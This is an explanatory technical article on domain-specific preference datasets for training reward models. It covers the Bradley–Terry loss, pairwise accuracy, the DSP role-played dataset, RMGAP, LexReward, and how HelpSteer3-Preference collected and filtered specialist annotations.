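# Domain-Specific Preference Datasets for Reward Models: Collection, Annotator Agreement and Comparison Across Domains

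## What a preference dataset records and what counts as a domain

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking the response that an annotator preferred. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these entries to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores responses to prompts. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

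The best-known preference datasets cover everyday requests to an assistant. Researchers have also built datasets for medicine, law, code, creative writing and other settings, because a patient and a programmer need different qualities in an answer. Whether a result from one of these datasets applies to another depends on what the entries record and on which of at least three meanings of "domain" is being used.

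### The preference pair

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why comparisons work as training data. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), every preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses and an annotation of which response is preferred. Together these form a preference pair, whose two responses are usually called "chosen" and "rejected".

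Lambert points out that a response labeled "chosen" is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. The label also drops information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response. They then threw out the pairs with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so strong and modest preferences look the same in the resulting data.

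### From comparisons to scores

To get from labels to scores, most reward models rely on an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

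Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. For this reason, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank whole chatbots, fixes one chatbot's score at zero. It also makes raw scores hard to compare between domains.

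Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function in the formula above. If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. The model behind all this is a simplification. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, notes that real preferences drift, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles, and have several dimensions that the method squashes into one number.

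The developer has the language model answer prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues first checked whether the difference between two answers' scores predicted how often crowdworkers would prefer the higher-scoring one. It did so very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, but they also found that the scores became unreliable once training pushed them much higher. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

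### Pairwise accuracy and the two kinds of reward model

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. For $N$ test pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The gap between the two scores doesn't affect accuracy, so a pair scored 1.2 and 0.2 counts the same as one scored 0.21 and 0.20. A model can't always reach 100%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on some older human-labelled test sets between 60 and 70%, because the annotators disagreed with each other.

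Reward models are either discriminative or generative. A discriminative reward model is a language model with an added output layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and returns a single number. The loss above trains it directly. A generative reward model writes out a judgement, often after some reasoning, and then gives a score or verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds on the same NVIDIA dataset. The best generative model reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test described in the next subsection, against 82.4% for the best discriminative one. Averaging 32 written judgements raised the generative model's score to 85.5%. However, even one written judgement took more than 100 times the computation of a discriminative score. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the language model tries, so discriminative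 models remain the practical choice there.

### General corpora and common tests

Three general corpora are the usual points of comparison. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of crowdworker choices. In one part, workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than human annotators, score every response. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. It has collected more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

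RewardBench is a test set of 2,985 pairs in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues tried to give each pair a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a wrong fact. By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on it, according to Wang and colleagues. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower. Part of that drop may come from the format. Most of its cases have one chosen response and three rejected ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing would find the best response only 25% of the time.

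*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how much length and formatting sway reward models. GPT-4o generated most of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and each response appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, one of the leading reward models of the time ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly, which is below chance.

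High accuracy on such a test does not guarantee a better language model after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation between scores on their own test and later performance, so how well a test predicts performance seems to depend on which pairs it includes.

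### Three meanings of "domain"

The most familiar meaning is the subject of the prompt. Wang and colleagues sort their 40,476 samples into General, STEM, Code and Multilingual, and RM-Bench has chat, code, math and safety. (Multilingual is not a subject, and neither is safety, but the sorting still goes by what the user asked for.)

"Domain" can also mean the role or audience that a response should suit. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset with four domains: Academy, Business, Entertainment, and Literature and Art. All four contain the same prompts but differ in which response counts as better.

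The remaining meaning of "domain" is a single dataset, with its own way of collecting and labelling. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, treated accuracy on a dataset's own held-out pairs as "in-domain" performance, and used RewardBench to test generalisation. In this usage, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are two domains, even though both cover general requests to an assistant.

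Cheng and colleagues' prompt "What are the top valuable movies?" shows how the three differ. Response A might discuss acting, cinematography and music in a few admired films, while response B might rank films by the money they made.

In a dataset organised by subject, this prompt is in a film section. Annotators, perhaps people who know cinema, label the pair once, for example by choosing A. A reward model trained on that section learns something about answers to film questions but gets no examples from code or law.

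In a dataset organised by role, the same prompt and two responses appear twice, with response A preferred for a film seminar and response B for a business meeting. A reward model that is given only the prompt and a response cannot rank both pairs correctly, because A would have to score higher than B in one and lower in the other. If the two labels are equally common, the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score and the predicted probability is 0.5. More data would not change this, so the developer has to write the role into the prompt or train a separate reward model for each role.

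If "domain" means the dataset, two domains can have the same texts and audience but different procedures for collecting preferences. For example, an HH-RLHF crowdworker comparing two responses would choose the one they found more helpful, and the dataset would exclude the pair if the preference was too weak. Under the UltraFeedback procedure, GPT-4 would grade the same responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average would be preferred. A Chatbot Arena visitor might rate them as a tie. There is no reason to expect these three judgments to agree.

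### What an accuracy gap can hide

Two preference datasets can differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, the annotators, the label scale and the filtering. They usually differ in all five, as the three general corpora and the Code part of HelpSteer3-Preference do.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Annotators | Label scale | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' own conversations | Mostly Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models | Crowdworkers | Choice with a strength, reduced to a binary label | Drops the weakest preferences |
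| UltraFeedback | Six public datasets | 17 models, four responses per prompt | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 on four aspects | Drops some overly long prompts |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own questions | More than 50 models by January 2024 | The same visitors | A, B, tie, both bad | Drops conversations that name a model or its maker |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Code | Conversations that ChatGPT users shared | 17 models, two responses per prompt | People with software engineering experience | −3 to 3, or neither valid | Keeps the three closest annotations; drops samples where these still differ widely |

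Even a single dataset can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena's operators change how often each model appears as they add and retire models. Votes from different years therefore compare responses from different mixes of models.

UltraRM, the reward model that Cui and colleagues trained, ranks 74.0% of pairs correctly on an OpenAI summarisation dataset and 65.2% on WebGPT, a dataset of answers to factual questions. Its training data included pairs from the summarisation dataset but none from WebGPT. A version trained on UltraFeedback alone scores 66.8% and 65.1%. Without this second version, readers could not tell that most of the original gap came from training on the summarisation dataset. The remaining 1.7 points could come from the subject, the annotators or the responses, so they don't establish that answers to questions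 are harder to judge than summaries.

The responses alone can change the figure. Shen and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair are and found many more pairs of very similar responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Such pairs are harder to rank, whatever their subject. Removing disputed pairs should have the opposite effect and make a test set look easier. Formatting can also matter. Wang and colleagues report that in RewardBench's math pairs, the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could score well on these pairs by detecting the box.

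Wang and colleagues found that annotators gave firm preferences in the General, STEM and Code parts of their dataset but hedged in the Multilingual part. They suggest this may be because a different company supplied the Multilingual annotators, or because the Multilingual prompts were easier, having come from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Annotators still gave firm preferences on the Code prompts, which came from the same collection. This is some evidence against the second explanation, although the collection's code questions might have been harder than its multilingual ones.

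Training on the same subject as the test does not guarantee a better score either. The discriminative model that Wang and colleagues trained only on Code pairs scored 65.5% on the code section of RM-Bench, below the 68.5% of the model trained only on STEM pairs. They suspect that the two sets of labels follow different criteria. The RM-Bench labels depend only on whether the code is correct, while their annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well.

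HH-RLHF shows how much a change of task can affect preference data, even within a single project. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced both its helpfulness and harmlessness parts, using nearly the same interface and models from the same family. The parts differed in the kind of request and the quality the workers were judging. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa.

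## Datasets whose domain preferences are written or scored by models

Domains would be easier to compare if the prompts, response models and labelling method stayed the same across them. This is expensive with human annotators because each domain would need its own group of people to label the same queries. As a cheaper substitute, Cheng and colleagues in 2023 had ChatGPT answer each query in four roles and used the role to determine which answer counted as better. Later projects state the preference in the prompt or score answers against a written list of criteria. For all of these datasets, it is unclear whether people who work in the domain would agree with the labels.

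### Four roles answering the same queries

Cheng and colleagues built the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset from 13,000 queries in the training data of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA language model tuned to follow instructions. They sent each query to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, four times, each time with a different system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the query). The prompts told the model to answer as an experienced researcher who speaks rationally and rigorously (Academy), a decisive and passionate corporate manager (Business), a witty talk show host (Entertainment) or a poet (Literature and Art). Each prompt included a few sample sentences in the right voice. The team also kept the original answer from the Alpaca data, written by an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, and labelled it "Normal".

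The role determines which answer is preferred. In the Academy data, the researcher's answer is preferred to the manager's, the talk show host's, the poet's and the Normal one. In the Business data, the manager's answer is preferred to the other four. For example, one query asks for a description of the economic system of the United States, and the talk show host's answer compares it to a sandwich. That answer is "chosen" in Entertainment and "rejected" in the other three domains.

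The 52K comparisons reported in the paper are for one domain, not the whole dataset. Each domain's own answer is paired with four others, and 13,000 times four is 52,000. The project's code repository, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, supports this reading because its conversion script writes a separate file of pairs for each domain. The four files together should hold about 208,000 pairs.

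The repository also puts all five answers to a query in the same file, either training or test, so a reward model never trains on DSP pairs for a query in the test file. The test file has 5% of the data, or roughly 650 queries and 2,600 pairs per domain.

### Three stages of training

Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each domain in three stages. They started with a 7-billion-parameter language model, either LLaMA or Alpaca, trained it as a reward model on general preference pairs, and then continued training it on pairs from one domain. For the general stage, they tried HH-RLHF alone and then a larger mix that added WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored its own and other models' answers to the Alpaca queries.

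The pairwise accuracies below are for the LLaMA models, each tested on its own domain.

| General training | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature and Art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
| HH-RLHF | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
| HH-RLHF, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

Training first on HH-RLHF raised the average by about five points, and every domain gained. The average was then 0.9 points lower with the extra general data. With 2,600 test pairs per domain, sampling error could move each figure by about a point, so this drop doesn't show that the extra data hurt. The Alpaca models started from the same average (77.91) but reached only 80.35 after HH-RLHF. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to its instruction data.

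The paper also tests how much general ability a reward model loses when it specialises. After training on HH-RLHF, the LLaMA model ranked 72.8% of the HH-RLHF test pairs correctly (the geometric mean of its accuracies on the helpful and harmless parts). After the domain stage, the four specialised models averaged 72.0%. Some losses on other datasets were larger. For example, the Entertainment model's accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 77.8%. These losses may depend on the learning rate in the domain stage, which is $10^{-6}$ in the paper but $10^{-7}$ in the repository's sample command.

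One remedy was the larger general mix. An Entertainment model that started from it still scored 96.5% on GPT-4-LLM, although this is partly because the mix contained training pairs from that same dataset. The other remedy was an imitation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \mu L_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on preference pairs. The second is the standard language-modeling loss, which falls as the model better predicts each next word of the prompt and the chosen response. One network produces both the score and the word predictions, so the second term should discourage changes that improve the ranking but damage the network's general understanding of text. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of this effect.

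Cheng and colleagues conclude that an imitation loss weight of 0.1 preserved general accuracy while barely reducing average domain accuracy, which fell from 83.07% to 82.90%. They base this on curves recorded during training, but the final accuracies in their appendix suggest that this weight did little to preserve general accuracy. Averaged over the four domain models, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 72.0% to 72.1%. A weight of 1 raised it to 72.4%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to specialisation, but average domain accuracy then dropped to 78.9%.

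### What the DSP labels record

No human chose any of the answers in DSP, and Cheng and colleagues describe the dataset as a simulation. A "chosen" label in Academy means that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the answer while playing a researcher. Real researchers might prefer the Normal answer or the one the model wrote while playing a manager.

For some queries, the role hardly affects the response. One query asks for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love". The researcher's sentence is about exploring new places with friends, and the manager's is about spending time with family and friends. Nobody could tell if the two labels were swapped, so pairs like this limit the accuracy any reward model can reach.

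For other queries, a reward model could rank the pairs from the first few words of each answer, because the voice reveals the label. On the economics question, the talk show host opens with "Well folks" and the poet opens with "Ah, a question of economics".

The response statistics are consistent with this. Average length ranges only from 137 to 145 words across the four roles, so it can't explain much of the difference in accuracy. Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) varies more, from 51.3 for Academy and 53.1 for Business to 60.8 for Literature and Art and 64.7 for Entertainment. Accuracy is lowest in Academy and Business, the two hardest domains to read, and highest in Entertainment, the easiest. Four domains are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this pattern if the reward models were learning to recognise a writing style.

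The paper's appendix has better evidence. Cheng and colleagues also trained a reward model to prefer the Normal answers, and it reached 92.1% accuracy, higher than for any of the four real domains. A different language model wrote the Normal answers, without a role, and this difference in source was apparently the easiest thing in the dataset to detect. Training on these pairs also lowered the reward model's accuracy on a different dataset, GPT-4-LLM, from 90.8% to 33.1%, far below chance.

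*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and template-like phrases among the cues that reward models exploit in this way. It proposes changing only the surface of a response and checking whether the gap between the two scores changes or the preference flips. For DSP, one could rewrite the host's answer in plain prose with the same content, then use the Entertainment model to rank the pair again. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a check.

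It isn't obvious what result to hope for, though. An audience at a comedy show does want jokes, so a reward model that detects jokes has learned part of a real preference. But it can't learn to tell a good joke from a bad one, because DSP never compares two Entertainment answers to the same query. It never compares two Academy answers either. When a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot for researchers, most of the candidate answers will already sound like a researcher, and the dataset provides no evidence about which of those is better.

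### Why one scorer cannot serve all four roles

As with the question about valuable movies, a scorer that sees only the query and the response cannot agree with both of two opposite labels. In DSP, this limits its accuracy to 62.5%. Each query produces 16 labelled pairs, four per domain. Twelve of them compare two role-played answers, and each of these appears in another domain with the opposite label, so the scorer gets exactly six of the twelve right (ties aside). The other four compare a role-played answer with the Normal one, and the scorer can get all four right by ranking Normal last, which brings its maximum to 10 out of 16.

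If a single model ranks the answers in the order Academy, Business, Entertainment, Literature and Art, Normal, it scores 100% on Academy, 75% on Business, 50% on Entertainment and 25% on Literature and Art. Another order could favour a different domain, but the average would be at most 62.5%, compared with 83% for the separate models.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) reused DSP and gave each simulated user one of five preference types. One type had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and the other three had 5% each. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model ranked 78.76% of pairs correctly for users of the two common types and 31.47% for the rest. The second figure is below chance because the model had learned the majority's ranking and applied it to users with different preferences. If the pairs follow DSP's own construction, a scorer that always ranked the two common types' answers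 first would average 25% on the three rare types, which is not far from the model's 31.47%.

Giving the model information about the user doesn't automatically solve this. Zhao and colleagues tested two methods that build a representation of each user, and both stayed below 34% accuracy on the rare types. Further training on minority data alone raised accuracy for those users to 82.7%, but accuracy for the majority fell to 49.4%. Their own method trains specialised models for the different groups, then trains a single model to reproduce their score differences. This single model also takes the user's identity and history as input. It reached 74.5% for the rare types and kept 78.7% for the common ones. A model can therefore learn the contradictory labels in DSP if its input identifies whose preference to apply and training gives the rare preferences enough weight.

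### Putting the preference into the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) states what the user wants in the prompt, which is simpler than giving the reward model the user's history. The benchmark has 1,097 instances in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each instance contains four responses to the same task in different styles, and each response has a prompt for which it is the correct choice.

Each instance started with a prompt from an existing benchmark and four style profiles. A profile set formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure at one of five levels each. Any two profiles had to differ by at least eight levels in total, so that the styles would be clearly distinct. Models from a pool of seven wrote the responses, and then a model read all four together and wrote a tailored prompt for each. For a task about armed robbery, the terse and highly formal response was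 paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Finally, models paraphrased every tailored prompt twice, giving three prompts per response and 12 per instance.

This fixes a weakness of DSP. Every response is preferred under its own prompts and rejected under the others, so a scorer that ignored the prompt would get 50% of pairs right and pick the right response out of four 25% of the time. Favoring one style or writer can't raise the score. A scorer could still match prompts to responses by their wording, since the model that wrote each prompt was shown the matching response and may have reused its vocabulary.

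Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a discriminative model trained on general preferences, had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. When choosing among four responses, it picked the right one 49.16% of the time. That figure would be about 34% if its pairwise errors were independent, so the errors seem to concentrate on particular prompts. The best result on the four-response test was 49.27%, from a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters that Zhou and Li asked to rank all four responses at once.

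The large model was much less stable than the Skywork model, giving the same ranking under all three phrasings of a prompt in only 16% of cases, compared with 58%. Its size also didn't help much with accuracy. Similarly, in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, one 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse in every domain than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

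The Skywork model ranked 73.1% of chat pairs correctly and 65.9% of reasoning pairs. Zhou and Li checked the maths and code responses for correctness, so the responses in a pair should differ only in style. They suspect that a derivation leaves less room for stylistic variation than a chat answer does. If they are right, the model scored lower on reasoning because the paired responses were more alike, and the gap is weak evidence of how well it judges reasoning.

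As in DSP, the preferences come from models. Two language models reviewed every instance, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the data. Zhou and Li note that they did not test whether a high score leads to a better chatbot after training, and that real users might phrase their wishes differently.

### Scoring legal answers against a rubric

Neither dataset can teach a reward model to tell a sound legal argument from a weak one written in the same style. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) targets this kind of judgement for Chinese law. Like UltraFeedback, it uses several models to answer each query and derives the pairs from scores, but its scores come from a rubric developed with legal experts. The experts listed what a good legal answer needs, compared model responses with reference answers to find typical errors, and sorted the requirements into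 three dimensions.

- Style is the language of the answer. A program compares it with 1,000 authentic Chinese judgments on its use of legal terms, subjective words, conjunctions, sentence length and common phrases.
- Element is the content. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives a score from 0 to 1 for the treatment of the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision, without seeing a reference answer.
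- Chain is the reasoning. If the task prescribes a series of steps, a program checks their order and completeness. Otherwise the language model judges them.

Five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each query. Cai and colleagues then paired answers with unequal scores, sometimes two strong answers with close scores and sometimes answers with scores further apart. DSP lacks pairs of strong answers. Answers of different quality often received the same score under the rubric, and these ties produced no pairs. For Element, the result was 2,244 pairs from 2,736 queries and cases, a small fraction of DSP's size.

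LexRM, a reward model, was trained on each dimension, starting from the Qwen3-8B language model. On Style, it had to pick an authentic text over one written by a model. On Element and Chain, it picked one of five answers, and the table shows the quality of its picks on an existing legal benchmark.

| Method | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.00 | 49.63 | 45.41 |
| The rubric itself | 79.00 | 60.27 | 47.80 |
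| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 68.04 | 50.19 |
| LexRM for that dimension | 81.75 | 66.32 | 50.46 |
| One LexRM merged from all three | 69.75 | 65.77 | 46.84 |

LexRM outperformed the rubric used to label its training data by six points on Element. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's finer scores, which can separate answers that tie under the rubric. Some of the gain may also come from legal knowledge already in Qwen3-8B.

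LexRM compares less favourably with Skywork, the general reward model that led the pairwise results on RMGAP and builds on the same language model as LexRM. Skywork beat LexRM on Element, trailed it by 0.27 points on Chain and lost by three points on Style. The Style test favours LexRM because the rubric rewards resemblance to authentic judgments and the correct answer in the test is the authentic text. LexRM achieved these results with much less training data, but they don't show that a legal reward model needs legal preference pairs.

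The Element figures are the most reliable because that benchmark checks statutes, charges, sentence lengths and other answers against known solutions and doesn't depend on the rubric. When Cai and colleagues used LexRM as the reward in reinforcement learning, the average Element score rose from 60.6 to 66.7, compared with 60.9 when they rewarded correct final answers. They did not report a run with Skywork as the reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the legal data.

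Merging the three LexRM models into one by adding up their changes to the original weights lowered scores by 12 points on Style and 3.6 on Chain. The merging method may have caused this loss, because good legal style and good legal reasoning don't conflict the way DSP's labels do. DSP's labels contradict each other, so no shared scorer can match them all.

### Cheap labels and the missing human check

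The strongest argument for model-made preferences is their low price. The 13,000 queries in DSP needed 52,000 calls to gpt-3.5-turbo, and the labelling rule turned the answers into 208,000 pairs at no extra cost. By contrast, for the code pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues needed several annotators with software engineering experience per sample. Model-made data also suits experiments that require a known right answer. Zhao and colleagues could decide exactly how many users held each preference, which nobody can do with real users.

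The other advantage is control. DSP uses the same queries, labelling rule and filtering in all four domains, and gpt-3.5-turbo played all four roles. Differences in annotators or query subjects therefore can't explain why accuracy is 78% on Business and 88% on Entertainment. The comparison between domains is unusually well controlled, but it covers only one model's impressions of roles such as manager and talk show host, so the gap can only reflect how distinctively the model played each role.

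LexReward is better supported because experts wrote the criteria and some of its tests have answers that don't depend on a model's scoring. Checking DSP would be inexpensive. Researchers and managers could label a few hundred of the existing pairs without seeing the roles, and the share in which they chose their own role's answer would show how far the remaining labels can stand in for their preferences.

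## How human preferences are collected in specialist domains

Projects that ask specialists to choose between answers must decide who qualifies, what they should look for and what to do when they disagree. HelpSteer3-Preference documents these decisions in detail, including the annotators' instructions. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset avoids some of them by inferring preferences from Reddit votes, and SciArena does so by letting researchers vote on answers to research questions.

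### Prompts, responses and annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang and colleagues drew their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The Code and Multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. The General and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that ends in April 2024. They split the sources this way because an earlier dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, had used ShareGPT prompts but left out those involving code or languages other than English.

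The team sampled ShareGPT by programming language or natural language, which made Python 38% of the Code subset and Chinese 30% of the Multilingual one. They sampled WildChat by topic and complexity. The responses came from 17 models popular in August 2024, including small ones such as Gemma (2 billion parameters) and large ones such as Nemotron 4 (340 billion). Two different models answered each prompt.

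Many prompts come from the middle of a conversation. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, Wang and colleagues had models from the same pool write new versions of the earlier assistant turns. A user's follow-up message can therefore refer to something no longer in the conversation, but they checked about a hundred conversations and found this rare. Annotators judged only the final response.

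More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed them.

| Subset | Samples | Prompts | Company | Extra requirement | Most common locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| STEM | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
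| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

These requirements are fairly coarse. STEM runs from biology to electrical engineering, and few people can judge both.

The instructions also limited which tasks the specialists annotated. Annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset is of almost no use for training a reward model for doctors or lawyers. Annotators outside the Code group skipped tasks that needed coding ability, and those outside the Multilingual group skipped tasks that needed another language. These rules keep the four subsets separate, but they leave no place for a programming question in Spanish.

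### What the annotators had to look for

An annotator first rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and wrote a justification of the helpfulness rating. Only then did they compare the two responses. The scale had six steps:

- −3, −2 and −1: response 1 is much better, better or slightly better.
- 1, 2 and 3: response 2 is slightly better, better or much better.

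Annotators could choose a seventh option, "neither response is valid", when both responses were too bad to compare meaningfully. They also explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model.

The rating scale has no option for a tie. Under the guidelines, annotators who thought two responses were tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better, so some "slightly better" labels reflect this rule rather than an annotator's preference.

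The guidelines also ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity were supposed to matter directly only when everything else was equal. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy, so a chemist who considered a wrong fact worse than a missed instruction was supposed to set that view aside. The labels therefore reflect both the specialists' knowledge and NVIDIA's definition of a good answer.

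Two subsets had extra rules. Code annotators had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Multilingual annotators had to penalise answers in the wrong language. An English answer to a Chinese prompt lost two points for clarity and a Japanese answer lost four, on the assumption that the user could probably read English. The answer's helpfulness score also fell, and the gap in helpfulness between the two responses determined whether the other one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better".

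The annotators' written reasons give some idea of what they valued in practice. Wang and colleagues counted keywords and found words related to correctness in 62% of the STEM reasons and 49% of the General ones. This is the cleanest comparison between domains in the dataset, because both subsets drew their prompts from WildChat, Scale AI managed both groups of annotators, the two groups lived in nearly the same mix of countries, and their reasons were about equally long. The gap therefore probably comes from the questions or from the annotators' degrees, but it's impossible to say which because nobody without a degree labelled the STEM pairs.

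In Code, the preferred responses were on average 19% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 9% in General and 11% in STEM. Code annotators also mentioned length or detail more often. The instruction about comments probably contributed, since comments make code longer, but longer answers may also have been more complete. In either case, a preference in Code reflects whether annotators would want to maintain the code more than whether it passes the tests.

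Multilingual annotators mention every quality less often in their reasons than General annotators do. This is weak evidence of what they valued, because their reasons averaged 144 characters, compared with 228 in General, and shorter reasons have less room for keywords.

### Turning several labels into one

Between three and five people labelled each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then applied these rules:

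1. If anyone chose "neither response is valid", drop the sample.
2. Keep the three labels that are closest to each other.
3. If those three labels differ by more than 2, drop the sample.
4. Average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number.
5. If the result is 0, keep the sample in the released dataset but don't use it to train reward models.

The following invented examples show the effect.

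| Labels | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Average 1.67, so response 2 is "better" |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | Average 0.33, so a tie and no use in training |
| −2, 2, 2 | −2, 2, 2 | Difference of 4, so dropped |
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Average 2, so response 2 is "better" |

The second example shows that a majority isn't enough for a pair to be kept. Because the scale has no zero, three labels with different signs can stay within 2 of each other only if all are −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to 0, which excludes the pair. So in every pair used for training, the three remaining labels agree on which response is better.

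The last two examples show that this unanimity can come from the selection. When one of three annotators dissents, the pair is removed, but when two of five dissent, their labels are dropped and the pair stays. With five labels, at least three must fall on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side never differ by more than 2, so the rule about large differences can never remove the pair. Whether a disputed pair is kept therefore depends partly on how many people labeled it.

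Wang and colleagues argue that a large disagreement suggests either a very subjective task or annotators who missed something important. Filtering out large disagreements removes these annotator errors, but it also removes real differences of opinion within a domain. If experienced programmers split over two sensible designs, a reward model trained on the remaining data won't learn that they did. The paper's weighted kappa values of 0.86 to 0.90, which measure agreement corrected for chance, also describe the labels after this filtering.

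### Why the Multilingual labels look different

When Wang and colleagues plotted the final labels, those for General, STEM and Code each had two peaks, near −2 and 2, while those for Multilingual had one peak, near a tie. This difference does not necessarily mean that answers in Korean or French are harder to tell apart than answers about Python.

The difference between General and Multilingual can't be attributed to language alone, because the annotation company, the source of the prompts, the annotators' countries and part of the instructions also change. Wang and colleagues suspect that either the company's habits or easier prompts explain the difference.

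The Code annotators gave firm preferences even though their prompts also came from ShareGPT, which suggests that the company is a better explanation than the prompt source. The annotators' location seems to matter less, since the Code group had far fewer Americans than the General group and still gave firm preferences.

HelpSteer2-Preference used English prompts from ShareGPT, and its labels also have a single peak near a tie. This pattern can therefore occur without prompts in other languages, and easy prompts remain a plausible cause outside code.

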